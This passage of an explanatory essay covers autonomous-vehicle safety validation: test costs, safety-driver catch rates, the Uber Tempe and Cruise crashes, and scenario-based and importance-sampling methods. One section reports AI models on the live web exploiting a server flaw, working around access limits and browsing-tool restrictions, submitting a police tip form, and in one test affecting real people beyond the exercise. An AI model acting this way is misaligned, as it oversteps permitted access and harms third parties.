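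A smaller developer can choose a narrower design domain, which Koopman and colleagues expect to be cheaper to explore, or share the cost of test methods with others. ENABLE-S3's *Testing & Validation of Highly Automated Systems* (2019) describes a European project in which 68 companies and research institutes spent €68 million over three years on common test tools for cars, ships, trains, farm machines and medical devices. A firm of Kelo's size would still find the average of €1 million each hard to match. The partners had concluded that certification through road tests alone was not feasible, and moved most of the effort into simulation.

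Independent assessors have even less money and no passenger fares to help pay for the miles. In a year, ten cars driven eight hours a day for 250 days cover 500,000 miles. An assessor with such a fleet would need about 18 months and $1.6 million to drive the 740,000 crash-free miles needed to show that the cars match the human drivers in the IIHS study. Even cars as good as Waymo's would have only a 39% chance of driving that far without a crash. The same test for deaths would take the ten cars 550 years.

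Koopman and colleagues therefore propose that the authorities repeat a random selection of the developer's own checks and audit how the developer works. This is affordable, but the assessor then depends on the developer's records. Kelo's log files show how easily such records can become useless, even when nobody has a reason to hide anything.

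## Accident risk when unvalidated systems are tested in the field

Road testing also puts people at risk. Regulators would like evidence that a car is safe before it drives on public roads, but developers can gather much of that evidence only there. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the car supplier Bosch argues that developers will always need some tests with real vehicles, partly on tracks and partly on open roads. His reasons are that engineers have to check a simulator against real vehicles before they can rely on it, and that neither simulation nor mathematical analysis is well suited to conditions nobody has thought of.

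The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, warned in 2018 that manufacturers cannot demonstrate safety by testing new technology on the road. The agency repeats this warning in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It wants manufacturers to define what makes the system safe before any road trial begins.

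In practice, developers address this problem by putting a safety driver in the car. The car may be unsafe alone but safe enough for a public road with an alert human supervising it. How safe this is depends on how well the driver catches the car's errors.

### Expected crashes

Call an error dangerous if it would end in a crash unless somebody intervened. Then

expected crashes = miles × dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses.

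Suppose a developer plans to drive 10 million miles, its cars make one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and the safety drivers catch 99.9% of them. The cars will make about 1,000 errors and the drivers will miss about one, so the developer should expect one crash. There is a 37% chance of no crashes and a 26% chance of two or more.

The 99.9% catch rate is the weak point. To show a rate that high with 95% confidence, the developer would need to see about 3,000 dangerous errors, all of them caught. At one error per 10,000 miles, this would take 30 million miles, three times the length of the planned test.

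The formula also leaves out some crashes. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal one described below. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. In another, the safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming car and steered into a parked one.

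### Why the catch rate falls as the car improves

At 25 mph, a car that makes one dangerous error per 10,000 miles makes one every 400 hours, or every ten working weeks. If engineers reduce the rate to one per 100,000 miles, the driver has to stay ready for about two working years between errors.

People are bad at supervising automated systems. The NTSB draws on studies of simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, in which people who supervised a machine gradually stopped checking it properly. Researchers call this automation complacency. The agency also cites a 1982 work by Davies and Parasuraman for the finding that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare.

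The table shows how this can change the expected number of crashes in 10 million miles. The catch rates are invented, because the research supports the direction of the change but gives no formula for safety drivers.

| Dangerous errors | Share caught | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 99.9% | 1 |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 99% | 1 |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 95% | 5 |
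| 1 per 10 million miles | no driver | 1 |

If the share of errors that drivers miss rises tenfold, a car that is ten times better crashes as often as before. If it rises fiftyfold, the better car crashes five times as often. The riskiest stage of a test programme may therefore come when the car is reliable enough that its driver gets bored but still far from reliable enough to drive alone. As the last row shows, a developer who removes a driver with a 99.9% catch rate needs a car with a thousandth of the original error rate to keep the crash rate the same.

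### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit, at a place without a crosswalk. The car was driving itself with one safety driver aboard. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did from its logs:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
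|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser scanner, detected an unknown object; the software predicted no movement |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object; the predicted path switched between none and straight along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The classification changed to bicycle, at first with no movement, then travelling along the next lane |
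| 1.5 | Back to unknown object, now partly in the car's path; the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it was no longer possible, and the software held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman in time as she walked steadily across the road. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

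Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Either those laps had not exposed the fault, or they had not led Uber to repair it. They are weak evidence of how the system would handle a person with a bicycle in the middle of a block at night.

Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The pause gave the software time to check whether a hazard was real and the driver time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if it could prevent the crash without exceeding a deceleration of 7 m/s² or increasing its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. Otherwise, it would slow gently and leave any further action to the driver.

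The second limit probably did more harm than the pause. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the point of impact. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Police found that 9 m/s² of braking was possible on this road. At that rate the car needed 20.7 m to stop, so it could just have stopped in time if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Real brakes take a moment to do so, but the impact would still have been far slower.

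### The driver and the missing safeguards

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. One lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where it later happened. On the final lap, she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

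If she had missed every error that began while she was looking down, her catch rate would have been 66%, and the 1,000 errors in the example would have caused 340 crashes instead of one. That is a worst case, since a short glance still leaves time to react.

The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The case is imperfect evidence of this, because most of the research concerns people whose attention drifts despite their efforts, and she had chosen to watch something else. But she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record and had recently received a performance award. Uber's infrequent checks had also caught 18 other drivers breaking its phone rule in under a year, so a developer who assumes 99.9% for a workforce like this is guessing.

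Several safeguards that could have backed up the safety driver were missing. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system drove, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, also staged the crash on a track with a dummy and a standard Volvo. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

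If an independent layer like this stops 85% of the crashes that get past the driver, it cuts one expected crash to 0.15. A second person in the car works the same way but less reliably, because two bored people can miss the same thing. Uber had removed its second operator in autumn 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. It rarely reviewed the recordings from its driver-facing camera and had no dedicated safety manager.

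The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Uber stopped road tests everywhere the next day and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. Each car now had two operators and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency, which allowed Volvo's emergency braking to stay on. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed. Uber also removed the one-second pause and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking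 could build up, and it reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed.

### Cruise, a crash in service

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, the robotaxi unit of General Motors. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the case among those that eroded public trust.

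This was not legally a test, because California had allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers without a safety driver and had extended that permission two months earlier. But the same recall report estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering such a fault even once. A fault this rare will usually appear first in service, with no one at the wheel, even if the cars have a permit.

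California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, leaving out the dragging.

### Injured test drivers

Test drivers can be hurt without any collision. In August 2026, TechCrunch published an investigation based on records from the US workplace safety agency. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) summarises the findings, which include at least 24 injuries to test drivers for Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, in 2024 and 2025. Sudden braking and swerving caused whiplash, sprains and other injuries. In one Waymo car, a fast-turning steering wheel bent a driver's hand until he heard a crack.

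BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* says that Transdev, a contractor that employs testers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025. One driver in Phoenix was unable to work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Calculating an injury rate would also require the number of hours or miles driven.

Uber suppressed hard braking to prevent false alarms, and a pedestrian died. Allowing hard braking avoids that mistake but causes some of the injuries to test drivers. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 their cars were still braking too hard, often because the system had wrongly detected something on the road. A Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that its driver missed 175 days of work, though braking was probably the right response. A developer can shift the risk between people outside the car and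 the person inside by changing how readily the car brakes. Reducing the risk for both requires better perception, and developers test on the road partly to collect the data needed to improve it.

### Software agents on the live internet

A software agent used only inside a company can still affect bystanders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models acted on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their browsing tool. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Haiku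 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its tip form. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal but has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

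In another test, the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. Like the Tempe test, in which Volvo's emergency brakes were off, this test ran without a protection that ordinary users would have had.

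Testers can isolate AI agents from the public environment far more easily than they can isolate cars, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default. But good behavior on a closed network doesn't show what a model would do with a real police form, so finding out still means risking an accident by testing an unvalidated system in the field.

### Limiting exposure

Every restriction on a field test changes some part of the formula. A small fleet drives fewer miles. A simple route should lead to fewer dangerous errors, although Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A low speed gives the driver more time and makes a crash less severe. At the deceleration police found possible in Tempe, a car needs 21 m to stop from 44 mph and 7 m from 25 mph.

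Developers then relax the restrictions in steps, as Waymo did in San Diego. Each step puts the car in conditions where it has not been tested, so the developer faces the generalisation problem again. A year of driving at 25 mph on a one-mile loop is weak evidence of how the car will drive at 45 mph on an avenue.

Expanding a fleet in small steps also gives people only limited protection. Suppose a fleet has driven 1 million miles without a serious crash, and an assessor knows nothing else about it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, its chance of reaching 275 million miles without one is 1 in 275. If the software stays the same, this is true whether the operator expands all at once or in fifty steps, because the chances for the separate steps multiply to the same number. But small steps let the operator stop sooner. If the first serious crash happens while 100 cars are on the road, the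 operator can repair the fault before 4,000 cars have it.

Regulators can make such steps a condition of a testing permit. In the US, NHTSA regulates vehicles but has traditionally let the states decide whether to permit road tests. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public service. Arizona required no application when Uber tested there. A March 2018 order required developers to send the state a written statement only if nobody was in the car, and the state had no process for checking it. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit.

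In Britain, a government code of practice covers road trials in which a driver or remote operator can take control, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for permits for passenger services. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 and the UN rules of June 2026 govern approval of finished vehicles, so national authorities still decide who may test a prototype on their roads. A pedestrian's protection during a trial therefore depends on the country or, in America, the state.

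NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes, which lets outsiders check how a fleet is doing. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo had probably driven more than 100 million miles in that time, and serious mistakes by other drivers caused many of the crashes. Raw totals are less informative, since IIHS judged only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged to be police-reportable. Reports come too late to protect the people in the crash, and they depend on the company's honesty, as Cruise's false report shows.

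### Consent and delay

Test drivers are paid for the risk they take and passengers choose to ride, but pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to take part. Bloomberg's *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* says the spread of driverless taxis can resemble "a vast social experiment", and medical experiments normally require participants to consent first.

The objection is weaker if the test makes traffic no more dangerous, because nobody asks pedestrians to consent to ordinary traffic either. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or about 41 in 10 million. The test fleet in the example makes 1,000 dangerous errors over that distance, so its own errors would cause fewer than 41 crashes if its drivers caught more than about 96% of them. The real threshold is higher, because many of the 41 human-driver crashes were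 other people's fault. If the test drivers caught 99.9% of the errors, pedestrians would be safer near a test car than near an ordinary one, but at 66% the fleet would crash about eight times as often as human drivers. Much of the dispute over consent therefore depends on the catch rate, which no developer knows before the test, and a bystander has good reason to object to an unknown risk even if it later proves small.

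The best-known case for accepting the risk is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario they explored, in some cases more than half a million, because the cars replaced human drivers sooner and kept improving.

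Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. If automated cars took over a tenth of those miles and halved the death rate on them, they would prevent about 1,600 deaths a year. Each month of delay in deploying them would then lead to about 140 additional deaths, more than almost any test programme could cause.

But the argument depends on knowing that the car is already safer than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% improvement in the death rate takes about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator who follows the RAND advice would in practice have to release cars that may be 10% safer but have not been shown to be. The advice applies even less to a prototype like Uber's, which was being tested on the road because it was not yet safe.

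It also assumes that an early crash does not itself cause a delay. Uber stopped testing for nine months after its crash in Tempe, and Cruise never recovered from its crash in San Francisco. If one crash stopped the whole industry for nine months, the same arithmetic would give about 1,200 additional deaths. Caution can therefore be faster, depending on how the public and regulators react to a death, which is hard to predict.

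In Tempe, the choice was much less stark than one between lives now and lives later, because Uber could have paid to keep a second operator in each car without slowing its testing. It removed the second operator partly to put more cars on the road, which saved time. At $1.40 a mile, a second operator costs $14 million over 10 million miles.

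## Chosen scenarios and simulation as substitutes for road miles

Developers can avoid much of the cost and danger of road testing by running chosen scenarios, mostly in simulation. If a taxi fleet meets a situation once a year, a simulator can run it a thousand times overnight. In their 2025 paper on the statistics of scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues report that the industry largely prefers this approach over driving hundreds of millions of miles. But to use it in place of those miles, an assessor has to turn the results into a failure rate for ordinary traffic and needs a reason to believe the car would behave the same way on a real road.

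### Full coverage and the risk that remains

Zhao and colleagues define the failure probability per scenario as the chance that a car fails in one concrete scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. The assessor decides what counts as a failure, such as a crash or a near miss. To get the overall figure θ, they again multiply each logical scenario's failure probability by its share of real use and add the results.

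Testers often report coverage instead, which is the fraction of logical scenarios or parameter combinations they have tried. Suppose a car fails in 1% of left turns across oncoming traffic and nowhere else. In a town where such turns make up 10% of all scenarios, its failure probability is one in 1,000. In a suburb where they make up 0.1%, it is one in 100,000. A test programme that includes every logical scenario has 100% coverage in both places.

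This problem remains even if no test fails. Suppose a tester divides the design domain into ten logical scenarios and runs 100 tests in each without a failure, picking situations within each scenario in their natural proportions. By the failure-free bound, the failure probability in any one scenario could still be about 3%. If all ten scenarios are equally common, the overall failure probability is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, the same as after 1,000 random tests. If one scenario makes up half of all driving, the upper limit is 1.5%. If the tester knows nothing about how common each scenario is, the limit is 3%.

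The coverage figure also depends on how the tester divided up the parameters. A tester who varies speed in steps of 5 km/h and one who uses steps of 1 km/h can both report 100%, so coverage is a poor guide to when testing can stop. Zhao and colleagues argue that this should depend on how much residual risk the assessor will accept, and estimating that risk again requires the shares.

### Which tests find the fault

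Neither chosen nor random tests are always better at finding faults, as Zhao and colleagues show with a model borrowed from software engineering. In the model, a car has one fault, which makes it fail in a set of situations called the failure region. If any test lands in that region, the developers repair the fault completely and break nothing else.

Let q be the car's failure probability before testing. After t random tests, the fault is still there with probability (1 − q)^t, so the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)^t. With chosen tests, it is

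q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ,

where tᵢ is the number of tests in logical scenario i, and dᵢ is the chance that one of those tests lands in the failure region.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 tests to divide among ten logical scenarios, and a fault occupies 2% of one scenario. If the tester divides them equally, 100 tests fall in the faulty scenario, and the probability of missing the fault is 0.98^100, or 0.13, however common that scenario is in traffic. If the tests are drawn at random from driving, that probability depends heavily on the scenario's share of driving. The table gives the probability of missing the fault.

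| Share of driving | 1,000 random tests | 100 tests per scenario | 500 random, 50 per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.00004 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

Equal allocation does better than random testing when the faulty scenario has a below-average share, here less than one tenth, and worse when its share is above average. The two methods do equally well at one tenth.

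If the scenario makes up 1% of driving, random testing leaves an expected failure probability of 0.00016, compared with 0.00003 under equal allocation. If it makes up half of driving, equal allocation leaves 0.0013, compared with almost nothing under random testing. Wrongly choosing equal allocation here adds about ten times as much expected failure probability as wrongly choosing random testing, because a fault in a common situation causes far more failures. A tester who doesn't know the scenario's share of driving could reasonably split the budget between the two methods, as in the last column.

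Some faults can appear in many logical scenarios. A camera blinded by low sun, for example, may miss a pedestrian, a lorry or a red light. If a fault is spread evenly over all scenarios, chosen tests do better than road driving only if each is more likely to expose it than a random moment in traffic. Tests that include low sun meet this condition for the camera fault, but difficult manoeuvres simulated only at noon will never expose it.

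The model assumes perfect repairs, which makes both methods look better than they would in practice. It also assumes a single fault, while real cars have more than one. Zhao and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Many test tools search automatically for scenarios that end in a crash. An easy way to produce one is to make another car do something outrageous. Li and colleagues collected counts of how often this happens:

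- For a tool called AV-Fuzzer, a manual analysis blamed the other vehicles for 151 of 192 simulated crashes.
- For another tool, DriveFuzz, the other vehicles caused 10 of 31.
- In a method that placed the other vehicles at random and kept them at constant speed, they caused all 1,109.

A developer who treated all 192 AV-Fuzzer crashes as failures of the tested car would overstate its failures almost fivefold. Engineers might then waste weeks on crashes they cannot prevent, or make the car so timid that it stops for no reason. Li and colleagues blame test designers who create extreme situations without checking what the tested car's brakes and engine can do. They also warn against tests that are too easy to distinguish a careful car from a reckless one, such as a green light that both can pass without changing speed.

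Good drivers avoid many crashes that would have been somebody else's fault, though, so blame isn't quite the right criterion. The UN rules for automated lane keeping instead compare the system with a careful and competent driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to simulated crashes by replaying each one with the other car on the same path and a mathematical model of a careful driver in place of the tested system. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts against the system.

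By this standard, the careful driver would have avoided only 7.3% of the crashes from a generator called STRIVE and 44.8% of those from another called SafeSim. Xiao and colleagues built their own generator, CARS, to produce avoidable crashes, and the careful driver would have avoided 88.7% of its crashes. STRIVE's attacking cars also exceeded a limit on plausible acceleration, sideways acceleration or jerk in 36% of the time steps, compared with 0.04% for CARS.

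The result depends on which model of a careful driver the tester uses. The CARS figure is 79.7% with a Japanese driver model and 97.1% with a model based on formal safety distances. All three models avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases. The main model can brake but not steer, which suits approaching another car from behind better than driving through a roundabout, and the figure drops to 57.5% at German roundabouts. The method covers only vehicles, so it can't yet sort crashes with pedestrians or cyclists.

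Sorting the crashes makes them much more useful for fixing the system, but it doesn't produce a failure rate, because the generator selects situations without accounting for how often they occur in traffic.

### Counting hard tests at their true weight

Importance sampling is the standard way to get a failure rate from tests that are harder than real traffic. The tester draws scenarios from an artificial distribution with too many hard ones, then gives each result a weight that undoes the exaggeration:

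θ ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ)F(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

Here n is the number of tests, F(x) is 1 if the car fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability of that scenario in real traffic, and Q(x) is its probability in the test. If a scenario is 500 times as likely in the test as in real traffic, each failure in it is weighted by 1/500.

The invented car from the earlier example fails once in 20,000 encounters with a slower car, because one encounter in 1,000 is hard and it fails in 5% of those. Suppose a tester makes half of 1,000 tests hard. Each hard test then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The car will fail about 25 of the 500 hard tests, so the estimate is 25 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The standard error is about 20% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision with encounters drawn at random from traffic would take around 510,000 tests.

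This saving depends on the tester correctly identifying which encounters are hard. Suppose the car also fails in one in 10,000 easy encounters, for a reason nobody expects. Its true failure rate then roughly triples, to about one in 6,700. But the 500 easy tests have a 95% chance of showing no failure, so the tester will usually still report about one in 20,000. In the other 5% of cases, a single easy failure raises the estimate to about one in 490, because each easy test has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or nearly 2. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but nearly every individual estimate in this example is wrong.

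Autopilots that lack rationality, and so fail easier tests after passing harder ones, are therefore also a problem for importance sampling. The tester can reduce the risk by drawing more of the tests from ordinary traffic, but importance sampling then saves less testing. If the tester never runs some type of situation, weighting the results cannot correct for the omission.

Computing the weights also requires P(x). If hard encounters are really one in 500, the tester's estimate is half what it should be, and the tester can't detect the error from the test results. So importance sampling reduces the number of tests, but the tester still needs to know the shares.

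### Finding the dangerous moments in a whole drive

A drive contains thousands of decisions by other road users. Liu and colleagues weight each drive by multiplying the ratios for all its moments. If another driver would cut in at a certain moment with probability one in 10,000, and the test raises this to one in ten, the drive gets a weight of 0.001. If the test does this twice in one drive, the weight is 0.000001.

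Liu and colleagues change only one car's behaviour at a time, because changing every car's at once would make the weights useless. At each moment, they score every manoeuvre by multiplying how often human drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash with the tested car. They alter the behaviour of the car with the highest score and let the others drive naturally.

This method comes from a 2021 paper by several of the same researchers. In 2023 Feng and colleagues extended it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, to train the surrounding cars to challenge the tested one. Such a program would normally learn very little from each mile, because almost all driving is uneventful. They therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data so that the program learned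 from the dangerous ones.

To calculate how likely a manoeuvre is to cause a crash, the tester needs to predict what the tested car will do, usually without access to its software. Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving as a stand-in. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that scenario collections built with a stand-in often work badly on systems that differ from it. The weights keep the estimate unbiased, but the tests concentrate on situations that are dangerous for the stand-in and may not be dangerous for the tested car. Yang and colleagues propose correcting the stand-in as test results come in, and drawing a fixed share of the tests from natural traffic so that every kind of failure has some chance of appearing.

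### A driving exam and a simulated town

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published an assessment that combines chosen scenarios with importance sampling. An outside body can run it without seeing the car's software. Its Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving licence exam and covers 14 skills. In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps through simulated traffic, and the testers estimate its crash rate.

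For each skill, the testers first work out how hard each situation is. When another car cuts in, for example, they calculate the braking needed to avoid it and compare this with how people braked in recorded traffic. They leave out trivial and impossible cases and sample the hard ones most densely. They run each case three times, and the car fails the skill if it collides even once.

A pass supports a claim about the whole skill only if we assume the car would pass similar cases too. Liu and colleagues assume that it very probably would, across a wider neighbourhood of cases around an easy case than around a hard one. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure in that neighbourhood to zero. This is close to the uniformity hypothesis, and Apollo's crashes between successful merges are a reason to doubt it. Without the assumption, a pass is much weaker evidence. If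 the 50 cases for a pedestrian at a crosswalk were a random sample, passing all 50 would still allow a failure rate of about 6%.

In Part II of their study, Liu and colleagues tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware system. It passed six of the 14 skills. These were the eight it failed:

| Situation | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
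| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the car's lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Another vehicle turns left | 99 | 55.6% |
| Another vehicle enters a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| The car turns right | 37 | 32.4% |
| The car enters a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 72 | 2.8% |
| The car turns left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% |

Autoware passed mostly by being cautious. When a car cut in, for instance, Autoware overreacted about four times out of five, and it often waited several seconds after a pedestrian had left the crosswalk.

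For the second test, Liu and colleagues built a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, with six signalled intersections and three roundabouts. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware crashes at a rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or once every 332 miles. That is about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one crash every 333,000 miles.

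The comparison is rough because the simulated crashes can include contacts at under 5 mph, which human drivers often don't report. But that could hardly explain a factor of a thousand. Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, so bad cameras didn't cause the crashes. Autoware might well have done worse using its own perception.

Autoware crashes too often to show how much simulated driving importance sampling can save. Estimating its crash rate to within 20% from ordinary simulated driving would take about 96 crashes, or 32,000 miles, which a few computers could simulate. For a car as good as human drivers, the same estimate would take 32 million miles. Accurately estimating the crash rate of such a car would be a harder test of importance sampling, because a stand-in is least likely to predict the car's few remaining failures.

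The laps revealed faults that the exam had missed. In the exam, Autoware made the right decision at a traffic light in all 40 cases. During the laps, it stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Its software for predicting other cars' movements did not account for traffic lights. Autoware also got stuck after planning a new path around a car that had edged into a small roundabout. This happened only when the two cars were in certain positions, and the developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

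Tests with real vehicles at Mcity were much smaller. A Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road. It passed all five tests in each scenario. Five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and Liu and colleagues describe the exercise only as a demonstration that the method works on a track. They also drove a Lincoln with Autoware among virtual cars on the empty track. In one run, the Lincoln had a green light and braked for a virtual car that ran the red, but still hit it.

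### Crashes in unremarkable conditions

Liu and colleagues argue that testers should not focus mainly on extreme situations, citing the finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involve no unusual conditions or behaviour. Their source is *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which covers 2,100 such crashes. It reports that about 5% happened near roadworks or an earlier incident, and that 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. The claim probably comes from subtracting both, which leaves about 93%. Nearly half the crashes involved driver-assistance systems, with a human responsible for the driving, so the figure is only partly about driverless cars.

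This figure is also a share of crashes, not a crash rate. Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so most crashes would happen there even if unusual conditions were far more dangerous per mile. If roadworks and incident sites made up 0.5% of the miles, for example, a 5% share of crashes would mean a crash rate more than ten times as high as elsewhere. For human drivers, such sites account for only 1.3% of crashes.

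The finding is still a good reason to include ordinary situations in a test programme. A fault in a common situation causes many crashes even if it is rarely triggered, and a tester who runs only extreme scenarios may never see it.

Abdel-Aty and Ding also compared 548 crashes of highly automated cars with human drivers' crashes at similar places and times. The odds that a crash involved an automated car were about five times higher at dawn or dusk and twice as high during turns. These odds are based only on crashes, so they do not measure risk per mile. But they suggest that situations that are hard for people may be the wrong ones for testing a machine, since few drivers would call a turn at dusk extreme.

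### Does the simulator match the road?

All the estimates from simulation so far assume that the car would behave the same way on a real road. Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic by filling it with virtual human drivers, who had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The close match is partly the result of tuning, because Liu and colleagues adjusted how often the virtual drivers made various errors, such as temporarily overlooking a nearby vehicle, until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. The match also doesn't show how people would respond to a car that stops at a green light, because human drivers seldom do that.

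An assessor can test a simulator more directly by running comparable scenarios in the simulator and on the road. Let θₛ and θᵣ be the car's true failure rates in the simulator and on the road, and let θ̂ₛ and θ̂ᵣ be the measured ones. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the measurements into three parts:

θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ = (θ̂ₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − θ̂ᵣ).

The first and third are sampling errors, which shrink as the assessor runs more scenarios. The second is the simulator's bias, which remains until someone improves the simulator.

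In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points. The measured difference is 1.15 points, and its standard error is

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) = 0.0088,

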